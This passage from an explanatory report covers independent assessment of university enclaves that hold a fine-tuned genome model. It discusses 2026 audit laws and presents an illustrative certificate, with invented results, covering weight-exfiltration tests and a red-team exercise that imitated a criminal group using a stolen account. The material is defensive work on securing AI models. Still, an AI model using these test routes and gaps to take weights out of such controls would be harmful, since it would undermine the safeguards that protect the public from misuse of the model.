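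All three arrangements also need rules on secrecy. The assessor can give the full report to the operator and the board, and a certificate to funders and data owners. The public could see a register listing each certificate's claims, its dates and whether it is still valid. Assessors also become targets, since a firm that examines six enclaves holds the plans of all six. The firm should keep those plans in its own enclave, which somebody should also test.

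### What the laws of 2026 require

The new audit laws mostly apply to large AI companies. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses the same term for companies with revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By a standard rule of thumb, training the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and nine trillion DNA bases, took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a fiftieth of that threshold. A university that fine-tunes such a model would fall far below both the revenue and the computing thresholds.

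California's legislature has also passed SB 813, on independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors. These bills could eventually help a funder find a qualified assessor, but neither is aimed at university enclaves. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no university signed it.

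None of these measures would require the example university to let anyone test its enclave. For now, only contracts can do that. The agency that paid for the fine-tuning can make a certificate a condition of the grant, and the laboratory that supplied the viral data can make it a condition of sharing. Both should do this before the university has the data, while they still have something to withhold.

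### A model certificate

The following certificate is illustrative and its results are invented. It words the example enclave's four claims so that an assessor can test them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Enclave | Genome model enclave, four servers in one building. The annex lists serial numbers and chip keys. |
| Claim 1 | No researcher account, and no administrator acting alone, can move the fine-tuned weights, an adapter, a checkpoint or a backup of these out of the enclave. Two administrators together can, and every attempt raises an alert within 5 minutes. Each researcher account can send out at most 50 megabytes a day. |
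| Claim 2 | No account receives an answer from the model more than 15 minutes after an administrator revokes it. |
| Claim 3 | No file leaves through the output queue until software has screened it and a reviewer has opened it. |
| Claim 4 | The log records every login, query and file release under the correct account. Any change to an entry raises an alert within 5 minutes. |
| Configuration | Approved software list 14, SHA-256 hash beginning 9f3a27c4. The list includes firewall and output-queue settings. |
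| Scripted tests, 2–20 November 2026 | Claim 1: 300 transfer attempts, 60 on each of five routes, and none succeeded (failure rate below 4.9% per route, with 95% confidence). Claim 2: 20 revoked accounts, the slowest shut out after 11 minutes (below 14%). Claim 3: 300 different marked files, none released (below 1%). Claim 4: 300 seeded events, all correct (below 1%). |
| Red-team audit | Four people for three weeks, imitating a criminal group with a stolen researcher account. They did not remove the dummy adapter. Staff noticed them on day 6. |
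| Assurance level | About AAL-2 |
| Not examined | Copies made before the weights entered the enclave; imitation of the model through queries; physical attacks on the chips; approved users who share their screens; whether the list of forbidden sequences is complete. |
| Open findings | The university took nine days to tell the enclave that an invented researcher had left, and her account worked throughout. Repair due 15 January 2027. |
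| Assessor | Drawn by lot and paid from the funders' pool. No other work for the university in the past three years. |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, if the public register shows it as current. |
| Suspended by | A failed nightly test; a server running software that is not on the approved list; an overdue repair. |
| Voided by | A copy of the weights found outside the enclave; a broken server seal that nobody can explain; a new model or a new building; an incident or change that the university concealed. |

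The enclave passes the second claim despite the open finding, because the 15 minutes start only when an administrator revokes the account. If the certificate contained only "access control: passed", a funder would not know about the nine-day delay. Because the certificate describes the delay, she can ask the university to check its staff list every day until it has made the repair.

The configuration entry refers to a list of approved software because a certificate for a single version would be out of date within days. The public register shows the number of the latest list the assessor has signed.

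Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A certificate on paper or in a PDF stays the same after its findings lapse, so the funder should check the register before each release of money or data instead of accepting a PDF from the university.

The rules for suspending and voiding a certificate also affect what the university reports. If every unplanned change voided the certificate, an engineer who had replaced a failed disk would have a strong reason not to report it. Under the model certificate, a change that the university reports promptly leads at most to a suspension until the assessor has repeated the relevant tests, which might take a day. If the university conceals a change and the assessor finds it, the certificate is void and the university has to apply again from the beginning.
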